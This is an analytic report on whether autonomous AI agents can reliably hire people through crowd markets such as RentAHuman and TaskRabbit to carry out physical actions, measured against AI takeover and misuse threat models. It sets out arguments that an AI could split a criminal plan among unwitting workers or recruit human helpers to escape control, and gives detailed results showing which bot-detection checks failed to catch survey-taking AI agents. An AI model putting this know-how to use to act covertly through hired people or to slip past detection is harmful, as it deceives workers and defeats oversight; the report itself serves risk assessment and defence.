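# How reliably can an autonomous AI agent buy physical actions from crowd markets?

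## The question, the markets, and the argument to be tested

A crowd market is an online platform where a requester, the person or program that posts and pays for a task, offers work to many strangers. Amazon opened the best-known one, Mechanical Turk, in 2005, and for most of the time since then requesters were people and firms. AI agents, which are programs that run on language models and carry out a series of steps with little human supervision, can now be requesters too. An agent with an account and a means of payment can write a task description, choose among applicants, and send the money. Several writers on AI risk conclude that an AI system without a body can already hire people to perform physical actions for it. Whether it can do so reliably is a separate question, which can be partly answered with about two decades of research on how often workers on these platforms accept and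 complete tasks.

### Why physical action matters in a threat model

A threat model sets out how harm could come about, including who or what might cause it, the steps and resources involved, and the weak points in the defences that would allow it. Security engineers write them for computer networks, and AI safety researchers for AI systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) breaks risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and assesses AI as a source of threat by its capability, intent and control. Hired labour belongs under capability because it affects what an agent could do if it, or the person using it, meant harm, but it does not show whether either ever would.

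Software alone can send messages, move money and break into other software, but it cannot carry a parcel, walk into a building or sign a paper form in front of a clerk. Defenders have long relied on this limit. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) describes the usual assumption that an attacker who needs physical help has to recruit accomplices through dark-web forums, encrypted messaging or personal contacts, and that the difficulty of doing so keeps attacks small, slow and hard to automate. If an agent can buy the same help on an open website, that assumption is wrong and the threat models that depend on it need to be revised. If it can buy only harmless errands, or if those errands often fail, the need for human help is still a real protection. Robots could also give AI physical reach, and RAND has raised the possibility that a software update could one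 day put millions of them in the service of a hostile AI, but people with hands, cars and identity papers are already here.

### Three kinds of market

Mechanical Turk, Prolific and other microtask markets offer short online jobs such as labelling a photograph, answering a survey or transcribing a receipt. Social scientists recruit their subjects there, so the ways this work goes wrong are unusually well documented, but almost none of the work is physical.

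Local gig platforms such as TaskRabbit sell work done at a given place, including errands, repairs and deliveries. They were designed for human customers, so an agent needs a customer to give it access. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, makes this point about Fiverr and Upwork, freelance sites that mostly handle longer and more skilled jobs, where the user must first give the agent card details, login credentials or both.

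Agent-facing marketplaces remove that step by letting software post tasks and pay workers directly. The main example is RentAHuman, which the software engineer Alex Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched on 1 February 2026. Agents connect to it through an API (a set of commands that one program can send to another) or through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. People can also post tasks through the website, and workers can't reliably tell whether a person or an agent posted a task.

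As a result, the evidence is richest for the market that involves the least physical work. The market most relevant to the claim about AI is less than a year old, so there is less evidence about it.

### One errand, from posting to payment

On 13 February 2026, RentAHuman carried a listing for someone to hand a man named David a cold Pepsi at the door of Soho House in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 that evening. The estimated time was half an hour, including buying the drink. Krook reproduces the listing and notes that an agent posted it on behalf of its user. Mehta and Deshkumar, who downloaded the platform's public listings a week later, describe what appears to be the same posting and trace it to a Model Context Protocol connection. They call it a complete path from a software command to a physical act, though they cannot rule out that a person was directing the session.

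Becher (2026) describes the steps of such an errand in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. The agent searches a directory of people by location and hourly rate. It can message one of them or post a "bounty", an open offer with instructions and a price. People apply, and the agent picks one. The platform then holds the payment in escrow. The worker buys the drink, hands it over at the door, and uploads proof, typically a photograph with a time stamp or location tag. The agent examines the proof, and if it approves the work, the platform releases the money.

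This can go wrong at nearly every step. Nobody in Barcelona may see the offer before half past seven. Someone may accept it and send a photograph of a different door. An honest worker may set out with the Pepsi, get stuck on the metro and arrive at eight, after David has left. Requesters can also be unreliable. Mehta and Deshkumar found that a requester can mark a bounty as completed without having taken anyone on. One of them applied for a small social media task, did it and sent a screenshot, but was neither accepted nor paid.

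A platform's "completed" label is therefore poor evidence that anything happened. This report instead uses true completion, which means that the worker did the task as specified and on time, regardless of what the evidence shows. An agent makes a false acceptance when it approves and pays for a task that doesn't meet this standard.

### What would make the capability dependable

An agent has a dependable capability for a kind of task when it can count on the task to actually be completed at a known rate, for a stated price, place and deadline, and that rate is high enough for the purpose. A plan with one irreplaceable step and no second chance needs a far higher rate than an errand to bring David a Pepsi, where failure only leaves him thirsty.

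Availability, possibility and willingness are weaker than dependability but easily mistaken for it. Availability means only that someone is listed. Becher reports that nearly 600,000 people had registered on RentAHuman by March 2026, but that number alone doesn't show how many would turn up. Possibility means only that an agent has succeeded once. The standard example is from 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 got a TaskRabbit worker to solve an image puzzle meant to keep software out. We can't calculate a success rate from that one case without knowing how many attempts were made. Willingness means that the agent will post the task in the first place. Safety training affects willingness and refusal tests measure it, but a fully willing agent may still be very bad at getting people to do the work.

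For a single task, the rate breaks into three parts:

P(true completion) = P(filled in time) × P(honest attempt, given a taker) × P(success, given an honest attempt)

An attempt is honest if the worker sets out to do what the two sides agreed. The formula leaves out cases where a dishonest worker happens to deliver anyway, which should be rare enough to ignore. The three parts need not be independent, because each is a rate among the cases that passed the previous step, but all three must describe the same kind of task on the same kind of market. Anyone who multiplies a fill rate from one platform by an honesty rate from another should call the result a rough estimate.

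If 80% of posted tasks find a taker in time, 90% of those get an honest attempt, and 90% of honest attempts end in true completion, then the share of posted tasks truly completed is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648, or about 65%. These rates are illustrative, not measured. More than a third of the tasks would be left undone, even though each rate is 80% or higher.

Some failures are also easier to detect than others. The agent can see that 20 tasks went unfilled, and it has paid nothing for them. The other 15 or so look like finished work until somebody checks. If the agent approved everything it received, about 19% of its payments would be for failed tasks.

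This matters for second attempts. Suppose the deadline allows one more try, with the same chances as the first. An agent that notices only the unfilled tasks and reposts them succeeds about 78% of the time. One that recognises and retries every failure succeeds about 88% of the time. The gain from retrying therefore depends on how well the agent checks results, which the formula leaves out.

### "An agent with money has hands"

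The claim that hiring solves an AI's lack of a body appears in two literatures, one on misuse and one on takeover.

Krook, a legal scholar at the University of Antwerp, makes the argument most explicitly. He argues that by hiring people, an agent gains their physical abilities, such as driving, moving objects and dealing with others face to face, before advanced robotics arrives. It also gains their senses, since a courier can report that the food smells bad. The best reason he offers is that an agent can split a plan into pieces that are each legal and dull, and give each piece to a different person. The workers then don't have to be persuaded, because none of them sees enough of the plan to object. Under criminal law, they may well count as innocent agents, meaning people whom someone else used to commit a crime without their knowledge.

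Mehta and Deshkumar reach a similar position from computer security. They write that the question about AI agents shifts from what the agents can do to what they can "pay a human to do". Compared with an underground forum, an open marketplace lets software do the recruiting, takes no special knowledge to find, replaces trust with escrow and reaches many countries. Its workers also see a task description without the purpose behind it. Mehta and Deshkumar saw people using the platform's software channels to automate abuse. They had only suggestive evidence of agents acting beyond their owners' wishes and no evidence of agents hijacked by outsiders.

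Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes, is the standard statement of the argument in the takeover literature. He assumes AI systems that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and estimates that the computing power used to train the first one could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He argues that these copies could earn money and recruit human allies, who would rent servers and property for them. To readers who doubt that anything without a body could be dangerous, he replies that we would be right to worry if a fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, comparable in number to our own, were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

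The human allies in Karnofsky's argument include more than crowd workers. His AIs recruit them through deception, threats and promises of good treatment later, and he presents each method as an example that his case does not depend on. Evidence that AI agents cannot reliably buy physical actions from crowd markets would therefore weaken his argument but not refute it. It would weaken Krook's argument more, because there the platforms are the mechanism.

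Writers who see the physical world as a bottleneck give different reasons, and they do not all dispute the same claim. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* responds to both Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has described a catastrophe in which an AI bribes or persuades one unwitting person to do some laboratory work. The critique's main point is that advanced technology requires not only clever instructions but also precision facilities, particular materials, repeated testing and skills that people acquire only by practice. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale. On this view, people hired online could not build an advanced factory from nothing in a few months, however capable their overseer. Two further objections are that authorities can freeze an agent's money and that managing large numbers of people is a skill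 that need not come with general problem-solving ability. The last objection is easier to test now that agents have begun to hire people than it was when the only evidence was intuition about future systems.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a more economic version of the argument in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR. Lee stresses that physical work is scattered. If an economy needs a resource from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine, and a machine that does 99% of a job still needs a person on the spot for the rest. He thinks an AI-run society would need tens of millions of people. He accepts that willing people with cameras and earpieces could carry out an AI's instructions a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he questions whether people would put up with it. On this view, a good part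 of the bottleneck is human cooperation, which crowd markets offer for sale.

Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety research, makes the same point in *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*. It argues that AI systems today would mostly need people to cause physical harm, and that the most dangerous actions require several people to agree, any of whom could refuse. It also says that AI systems have already convinced some people to act for them, including some who came to believe that a chatbot was sentient.

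Michael Vermeer of RAND takes a middle position in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating once people are gone. The attempt would fail if any one of these were missing. The team judged the combination very hard to achieve but could not rule it out.

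Much of this dispute is about how much labour is needed. One errand, one laboratory step and the upkeep of an industrial economy require very different amounts, and a market could supply enough for the errand but not nearly enough for the economy. Cotra guesses that sustaining the existing AI population takes tens of millions of people today. She argues that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced or willing helpers become a serious concern. She also warns in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that dependence on people is not in itself reassuring, because AI systems could plausibly take control and keep it while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

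### Seven premises

Stated in full, the claim that an agent with money has hands rests on seven premises:

1. Tasks find takers. Someone suitable accepts the task at the offered price and in time.
2. Takers work honestly. They neither do less than they agreed while claiming full pay, nor claim pay through a false identity, a false location or invented evidence.
3. This carries over to physical work, where the worker has to be in a particular place at a particular hour.
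4. The agent can tell whether the worker did the task.
5. Agents hire competently. They write usable instructions, set a workable price, choose sensibly among applicants and cope when something unexpected happens.
6. All this holds for suspicious tasks, which a worker, a platform or a bystander might refuse or report.
7. It holds across long plans, in which many people must succeed and one wrong instruction can make several of them fail together.

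Each premise can fail separately, and the evidence for some goes out of date faster than for others. A ten-year-old study may still be a fair guide to whether people accept tasks and do them honestly, because that depends mainly on the workers. Whether agents can check work and manage people depends largely on the AI models, so even last year's results may be out of date. The published arguments also don't depend equally on all seven premises. Yudkowsky's sketch requires one person to do one strange job well. Krook's argument requires the suspicious tasks to go through, but a small team would be enough. Karnofsky's scenario involves long plans and many helpers, though he allows for threats and promises partly replacing wages.

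## Whether a posted task finds a worker

The usual evidence for the first premise, that tasks find takers, is the number of people who have signed up. In December 2026 RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles and listed over 100 countries. But a task gets done only if someone applies, the requester hires them, and they do the work. The best counts of sign-ups, applications, hires and completed work are from February 2026. By Mehta and Deshkumar's figures, the site had about 539,000 profiles that month, between 30,000 and 51,000 applications, and at most 295 filled places. Only two listings marked as completed showed that the requester had hired anyone.

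### Profiles and listings

RentAHuman grew very quickly and then almost stopped growing. According to the founder, as reported in The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, more than 130 people signed up on the first night and the site had 10,000 users within 48 hours. Some weeks later, the technology news site Futurism reported over 660,000. By July the total was more than 776,000, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), so the next five months added only about 11,000, or 1.4%.

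Many of these profiles may not represent anyone who could take a job. The German newspaper Die Zeit investigated the site, and Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) summarises the findings. Christopher Helm, a business informatics researcher, discovered that the platform's internal data was open to anyone and downloaded it in February. Of 500,000 profiles, more than 400,000 were duplicates. Two-thirds of the rest listed no skills or other details, which would leave roughly 33,000 profiles that an agent could usefully search. This account is second-hand and comes from a company that uses the story to advertise its own AI tools, so the exact numbers may be inaccurate. A separate leak also suggests that the site had far fewer users than it advertised. PointGuard AI's *RentAHuman Agentic Marketplace Leak Exposes 187K User Emails* reports that the security researcher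 Gal Nagli accessed similarly unprotected data in March, and that it held 187,714 personal email addresses. That is more than Helm's count of unique profiles, but less than a third of the profiles the site was advertising.

The homepage doesn't give a total number of tasks. The closest figure comes from *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), which found 980 listings, both open and closed, in a search of the public site on 31 May. The search may have missed some, but it suggests that the site had roughly 700 to 800 advertised profiles per listing. Requesters had already cancelled 54% of the listings in the sample. YeckehZaare rightly doesn't treat these as failed work, because a cancelled listing doesn't show whether anyone was willing to do the job.

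About a fifth of the posts in the sample were promotions, offers of services or posts that asked nobody to do anything, rather than tasks. Within a week of the launch, Futurism reported that people looking for work had filled the task board with advertisements for themselves. Rival sites had too few listings to widen the evidence. YeckehZaare found one listing on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans, and a second check in August found four on GoHireHumans and no open ones on Human Pages. Almost everything we know about agent-facing marketplaces therefore concerns one company.

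### The February listings

On 20 February 2026, Mehta and Deshkumar retrieved 303 listings through an interface that anyone could query. The listings had been posted on 14 days since 5 February. Each states how many workers the requester wants, and together they offered 12,049 places. RentAHuman's homepage showed this number as "total bounties", which made the market look about 40 times larger than the number of listings would. The median price was $25 per worker, and 37.5% of listings offered less than $10.

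| Status on 20 February | Listings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 37 | 12.2% |
| Assigned | 39 | 12.9% |
| Partially filled | 9 | 3.0% |
| Cancelled | 50 | 16.5% |
| Open | 168 | 55.4% |

The table counts 37 of the 303 listings as completed, but 35 of those had no filled places, so "completed" mostly meant that the requester had closed the listing. A better measure is the number of listings on which a requester had taken on at least one person. Adding the assigned listings, the partially filled ones and the two completed ones with a worker gives 50, a fill rate of 16.5% by task. Listings still open at the time of the snapshot could have found someone later, but most had already had a fair chance, since more than half of all the listings went up between 5 and 9 February, at least 11 days earlier.

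The fill rate by place is lower, and the study gives two versions of it. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 295 of 303 listings were "filled or partially filled", which cannot be right when 168 were open and 50 cancelled. Their next sentence attributes 194 of the 295 fills to nine listings, so the 295 must be places, which would be 2.4% of the 12,049 on offer. A table gives 0.8%, which would be about 96 places, and they do not explain the difference.

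The application totals also differ, with 50,953 in the text and 29,953 in the table. The smaller number is probably right, since it equals the sum of the table's three posting channels and fits the rate at which views turned into applications. Whichever figures are correct, the main result holds that more than 97% of places were empty while applications outnumbered places by at least two to one.

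Even a correct fill rate by place would be a poor measure of how often errands find workers, because a single campaign to buy social media follows could offer 500 places and count as much as 500 separate deliveries. Only 14 of the 303 listings required the worker to be somewhere in person. Mehta and Deshkumar call this 8.3%, but it is 4.6%. They may have divided by the 168 open listings, which does give 8.3%. They give no separate fill rate for those 14, so their study doesn't show whether physical tasks on the site found workers.

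### Applicants who never hear back

For most tasks on RentAHuman, people applied to do the work but requesters did not take them on, so the unfilled places don't show a shortage of workers. The median listing drew 29 applications, and one drew 7,815.

In Mehta and Deshkumar's unpaid test task, the requester got an Instagram follow without accepting the application. They call this pattern "engage-then-ghost" and read the 35 empty "completed" listings as a sign that requesters were exploiting it widely. One test is weak evidence for that conclusion. A requester who hired someone by private message, or who lost interest, would leave the same record, and Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a new market with few transactions could explain part of the gap.

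The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers describes a similar experience as a worker in *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (Ars Technica, 2026). He first offered to work for $20 an hour, well below the site's default of $50, and heard nothing all afternoon. He cut his rate to $5 and still heard nothing. He then applied for a $10 job to listen to a podcast and tweet about it, and got no reply.

Wilkins reports in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* that Rogers next applied to deliver flowers to the AI company Anthropic for $110, and an agent accepted him within minutes. He then learned that the delivery was a publicity stunt for an AI start-up and decided not to do it. The agent sent him ten messages within a day, but he did not change his mind. The task had found a worker on the platform, but nobody had started the delivery.

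Rogers did set out for his last job, putting up flyers at 50 cents each. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, his contact changed the meeting point while he was in a taxi, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. He earned nothing in the two days. One reporter's experience on a site less than a month old can't establish a failure rate, but of the four ways he tried to get or do work, only the flower delivery failed because he was unwilling to do it.

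Having many applicants doesn't guarantee that a task gets done. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* mentions a $40 task to collect a parcel in San Francisco that attracted 30 applicants and was still not done two days later. The report doesn't explain why, but with that many applicants, the requester most likely chose nobody or chose badly.

Workers did complete some tasks. Gadget Review reports that Pierre Vannier, a start-up chief executive, was paid for checking some software credentials, and Futurism describes a man who stood at Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing with a poster saying that an AI had hired him. These cases seem to conflict with Helm's finding that every profile in the February data showed zero bookings. One possible explanation is that the bookings column covered only direct bookings of a named person, which the platform handles separately from bounties.

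On its Y Combinator page, RentAHuman lists later work such as collecting data for robotics firms and helping to run a laundromat managed by AI, but it does not say how many tasks were completed. It also reports $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch, but this is weak evidence of finished work because some workers were paying $10 a month for a verification badge that was supposed to show them to agents more often.

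Research on older online labour markets also suggests that whether a job is filled depends heavily on the requester. *Missing trade in tasks*, a study of an online market where employers hire from around the world, found that jobs posted by experienced employers were twice as likely to be filled as others. The difference did not come from who applied or what wages they asked for. Experienced employers had learned to get more out of hiring, and those who gained little from it had tended to leave. Nearly every requester on RentAHuman in February was new to the site, and many were probably just curious, so a low fill rate is unsurprising.

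Employers also consider only some of their applicants. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms*, estimate that the average buyer of short online tasks considers only 18 workers, and that early applicants are the most likely to be considered. The median RentAHuman listing had 29 applicants. An AI agent could read all 29 applications, or all 7,815, in the time a person takes to read a few. It might not choose well, but it wouldn't need to keep applicants waiting for an answer.

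Although a large number of workers had registered, only 52% of the genuine tasks in YeckehZaare's May sample showed any applications. Some of the others may have been cancelled before anyone could respond, and some may have asked for too much or paid too little.

### TaskRabbit

A local market with regular customers behaves differently. In *Outsourcing Tasks Online*, Cullen and Farronato compared periods of high and low demand for domestic tasks on TaskRabbit when the company was still expanding. They found that supply was highly elastic. When demand doubled, workers performed almost twice as many tasks, prices hardly rose, and the chance of a requested task finding a worker fell only slightly.

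This is the most encouraging evidence available for an agent. In a city where the market already works, a few extra errands would not raise the price or noticeably lower anyone's odds of finding a worker. Workers seem to have spare hours they will fill for pay. RentAHuman's unanswered applicants are consistent with this, though that market has far more spare hours and far fewer customers.

This result describes how the odds of finding a worker change, not how high they are, so a chance that falls "only slightly" could start at 90% or at 50%. Growth also varied considerably from city to city, so an average across TaskRabbit's markets may not describe any particular one. The customers were also asking for ordinary help around the home, and a worker who would assemble a wardrobe may be less willing to bring a cold Pepsi to a stranger outside a club at exactly 7:30.

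### Price, notice and place

Neither of the RentAHuman studies reports how often workers accepted tasks at different prices, distances or hours of notice. A simple model at least shows how the three are connected. Suppose that *n* people see the task in time and could do it, that each would agree with probability *p*, and that they decide independently. Then

P(at least one taker) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

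Place and notice mainly affect how many people see the task (*n*), while price mainly affects each person's chance of agreeing (*p*). Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people see the task and each has a 2% chance of agreeing. The chance of at least one taker is then 87%. If the deadline is so short that only half of them see it, the chance falls to 64%. In a small town with ten possible workers, it is 18%. Doubling each person's chance of agreeing to 4% there, perhaps with a much higher fee, raises it only to 34%. Getting back to 87% would require each of the ten to have about an 18% chance of agreeing, nine times the original figure. Raising the fee therefore works well when potential workers are reluctant, but poorly when there are few of them.

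The limited evidence on price gives little sign that an agent would have to pay unusual sums for an ordinary errand in a busy city. Thirty people applied to collect a parcel for $40, and 31 applied for a $90 commission to design a robot's outer shell, which an agent had apparently posted to get itself a body. On TaskRabbit, prices barely changed when demand doubled. But nobody has posted the same task at several prices on RentAHuman and counted the applicants, so we can't say how many more an extra $20 would attract.

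A task must be posted early enough for people to see the offer and reach the place, and for the requester to pick one of them. An agent can do little about travel time, but it can pick a worker almost immediately, as the agent with the flowers did. That should help most with tasks due the same day, provided someone nearby is looking at the site.

Location is probably the hardest constraint to overcome by paying more. The February listings named 78 cities in 46 countries, with 36 listings in the United States, 15 in Pakistan and 7 in Canada. These figures show where requesters wanted work, not where workers lived. Even if all 187,714 leaked email addresses belonged to different people ready to work, an even spread across 100 countries would put fewer than 1,900 in each. The true distribution is surely uneven, with plenty of people in San Francisco and none in most small towns. A requester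 can pay someone to travel from the nearest city, but then the fee has to cover the journey and the task needs more notice.

The model's assumption that workers decide independently also fails just when a deadline is tight. Heavy snow, a transport strike or a public holiday can keep all the nearby workers at home at once, and then 100 workers are not much better than ten.

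## Bots, fraud and shirking in paid online tasks

Once someone accepts a task, the requester depends on that person to attempt it honestly. Nearly all measurements of how often people do so come from surveys that social scientists ran on microtask markets. Published estimates of the share of bad responses range from about 1% to 97%. Much of that spread comes from researchers counting different things under similar names, though platforms also differ.

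### Four ways to fail one task

Suppose a requester offers adults in the United States $1 to watch a short video about recycling and write two sentences summarising it. One worker watches the whole video but misreads the question and writes about his own recycling, which is an honest error. Another shirks by leaving the video running in a background tab and typing "nice" to collect the dollar. A man in Venezuela does the task through an account he bought from an American. This is fraud even if he summarises the video well, because he is claiming his pay under a false identity. A program that reads the subtitles and writes two fluent sentences produces a bot submission, and so does a real person who pastes in a chatbot's answer.

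Each failure needs its own remedy. A clearer question would have fixed the answer about recycling habits, but not the other three. Shirking responds to incentives. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, cite an experiment in which workers gave better data when the pay was higher. A requester can also refuse to pay for bad work, though academics seldom do. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* points out that researchers are expected to pay everyone who finishes, so careless workers can keep good approval ratings.

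Higher pay does not stop fraud or bots and may attract more of both, since it makes an American account worth more. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) promised money to language models. Across 23 models, average accuracy on a set of simple tasks was 68.1% when the prompt ruled out any pay and 68.6% when it promised $0.50 per correct answer. The person running the software cares about the money, but can earn more by running it more often. To catch fraud and bots, a requester has to check who the worker is or how the answer was produced.

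### The people behind the "bots"

Most of the early evidence comes from Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Its fraud rates are historical, but they are still the fullest record of how strangers behave in a large, lightly screened pool.

In the summer of 2018, researchers using MTurk suddenly began receiving nonsense answers. Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, found that these came mostly from people, though many had blamed bots. They re-examined about 25,000 responses to their own surveys, which were open only to US workers with good approval ratings. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20% of responses came from foreign internet addresses or from rented servers that hide a user's location. The share had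 already passed 15% in April 2015.

Of 576 people who completed a $0.75 survey on 22 August 2018, 96 (16.7%) were masking their location or answering from abroad. Some may have been Americans on holiday or people who value their privacy. Five quality checks, such as whether a person's stated age matched their year of birth, flagged only 39 people (6.8%). About 26% of those with a suspect location failed at least one check, compared with 2.8% of the others.

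Roughly three-quarters of the apparent fraudsters handed in work that looked fine. Some seem to have worked hard at it. People using masking servers took an average of 135 seconds to answer four questions about American politics, while people with ordinary US addresses took 30, which suggests the first group was looking up the answers. Only six people reached a test for automated software and failed to submit it, so there were probably very few bots.

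Jaffe, Moss and colleagues later tracked down some of the workers. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes their studies, which ran from 2018 to 2023. The researchers showed pictures of everyday objects to respondents with a record of bad data, and 96% gave the Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for an aubergine. They then held video interviews with suspected bots, who turned out to be people. They also found social networks where members swapped advice on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk accounts for sale. Leib Litman, one of the researchers, co-founded CloudResearch, which sells screened survey samples and so gains from worries about unscreened ones, but the video interviews are still strong evidence that people were behind the suspected bots.

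### Workers with chatbots

Language models made it easy for these workers to submit good English that they had not written. In an early study in 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise the abstracts of research papers. Using keystroke data and a text classifier, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Their sample was only a few dozen people, and few tasks would tempt workers more to use a model than summarising. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use in text-heavy crowd work at nearly a third.

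Asking workers not to use language models helps only somewhat. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that in a later study by Veselovsky and colleagues, up to 24% of workers used one even though the instructions explicitly forbade it.

The rate on Prolific appears to be lower. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 participants between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted answers that they had apparently not typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. The method can't distinguish a chatbot from other outside help. The flagged participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the rest, so a requester who chose workers by answer quality would have favoured them.

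Belotti and colleagues estimated how much a worker could earn by having a model do the work. They gave the 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, including adding numbers, decoding letters and counting the zeros in a grid, with 20 items per task. They assumed a payment of $0.25 per correct answer, so a perfect score on one task would earn $5. After paying to run the model, the worker would keep between $2.66 and $3.92 per task, depending on the model. The best earner, GPT-5.4, cost less than $0.25 per 20 items and got 82.5% right.

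The calculation leaves out the time spent copying answers across and the risk of losing the account. Most of the models also did badly on some tasks, averaging only 25% on Sudoku and 27% on counting zeros. But a worker who knew the best model for each task would have got 93.1% right overall, and 85% on each of those two. The newest models tested date from March 2026, so a worker today would probably do better.

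### Agents that take the whole survey

In 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an agent that could take a survey alone, whereas a worker who uses a chatbot still has to sit at the computer. The agent read each page, passed the questions to OpenAI's o4-mini model and typed the answers letter by letter, with humanlike mouse movements. On one question, humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first digits of pi. The agent typed 17 every time.

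404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that Westwood's AI agent evaded detection 99.8% of the time. That figure is the share of attention checks the agent passed in Westwood's own survey. It does not measure how often such an agent could open an account on a platform, get into someone else's survey and collect the money, which Litman suggests is much harder.

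Attention checks were also a poor defence to begin with. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* notes that their designers meant them to catch distracted or confused people rather than an opponent that adapts.

Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider set of defences in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*. In October and November 2025, they gave 3,242 Prolific participants a survey about attitudes to AI. In early 2026, they had nine AI agents take the same survey 40 times each. They instructed the agents to pose as a person of a given age and sex, to type instead of pasting, and to ignore hidden commands. The human answers served as a comparison, so the study doesn't show how many bots are on Prolific.

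| Check | Share of 360 runs caught | Caught and missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, which blocks automated traffic | 0% | Missed all nine agents |
| Hidden text asking for the agent's instructions | 0% | Missed all nine agents |
| Asking whether the respondent used AI | 6% | Gemini 2.5 Flash admitted it in 40% of runs; the others rarely or never did |
| A picture resembling a famous optical illusion | 14% | Missed GPT-4o and Manus every time |
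| Logging attempts to paste | 22% | Caught Perplexity Comet and GPT Agent every time; missed the other seven |
| reCAPTCHA v3, Google's score for humanlike behaviour | 34% | Caught Browser Use and Manus every time; missed three agents completely |
| A command to mention mango ice cream, hidden in a tiny box | 56% | Caught all five agents built on open-source software; missed all four commercial ones |
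| An invisible tick-box | 59% | Caught Browser Use every time, but GPT Agent only once in 40 runs |

The best single check missed about four runs in ten. But different agents failed different checks, and three checks together (the paste log, reCAPTCHA and the mango command) would have caught all 360 runs. Rilla and colleagues did not tune their agents to evade detection, and someone who knew about those three checks could probably build an agent that passes them.

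Written answers separated people from software better than timing or ratings did. On average, every agent's free-text answers were far from the human ones in meaning, and agents running on freely downloadable models were furthest. These are group averages, so they don't show how reliably a requester could tell whether a single answer came from a person or from software.

The cost of running an AI agent is less of a deterrent to survey fraud than it used to be. Three of the agents ran on the researchers' own computer and cost only the electricity, although the computer was powerful and expensive. Five others cost between $0.04 and $0.60 per survey. Human participants were each paid £0.75, so only Manus, at $1.81 per survey, would certainly have cost more to run than it earned.

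### Why the published rates disagree

The most alarming estimate comes from Webb and Tangney's *Too Good to Be True* (2022), which judged at best 14 of the 529 people in a Mechanical Turk sample (2.6%) to be valid. Readers widely took this to mean that bots had overrun the platform. Cuskley and Sulik's *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers* (2024) breaks down the exclusions. 193 people were not eligible and 136 failed a quiz about the consent form, so 329 never took part. Another 44 gave up. The 14 valid responses are 9% of the remaining 156.

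That is still very low, but the survey may explain much of it. It took up to 50 minutes, paid about $6 and asked for at least 20 sentences of open-ended writing. Attention checks removed 16 of the 156, about 10%, while participants in laboratory studies fail such checks at rates of 14% to 28%. A failed check is therefore weak evidence that a respondent is a bot, or even cheating.

The share of good respondents also depends on screening. Douglas and colleagues ran one survey on several platforms and counted the respondents who met all their quality criteria, which covered attention, speed, a unique location and the respondent's own opinion of their data. On Mechanical Turk, 26.4% of 500 respondents qualified. CloudResearch drew on the same pool of workers but filtered it first, and 62.0% of its 505 respondents qualified. On Prolific, 67.9% of 496 did. Each qualifying respondent cost $4.36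 on unfiltered Mechanical Turk and about $2 on CloudResearch and Prolific.

The 74% of Mechanical Turk workers who failed at least one criterion were not necessarily dishonest. Each of the five attention checks had a pass rate of at least 75%. The share who met every criterion was low partly because only 53.4% had a unique location and only 54.4% thought their own data good enough to use. A group of university students also took the survey for course credit. Nobody had reason to doubt who they were, and the researchers waived the location test for them, yet only 52.8% met the remaining criteria.

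Two versions of the same paper give different descriptions of what appears to be the same 45% figure. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution*, the 2025 version, said up to 45% of submissions in the team's own studies clearly involved a language model. In the 2026 version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, the figure is the share of participants in a Prolific pilot who tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some were surely using a chatbot, but people also copy text to translate it or to save their answer. A requester who rejected everyone flagged by a paste log could turn away many honest workers.

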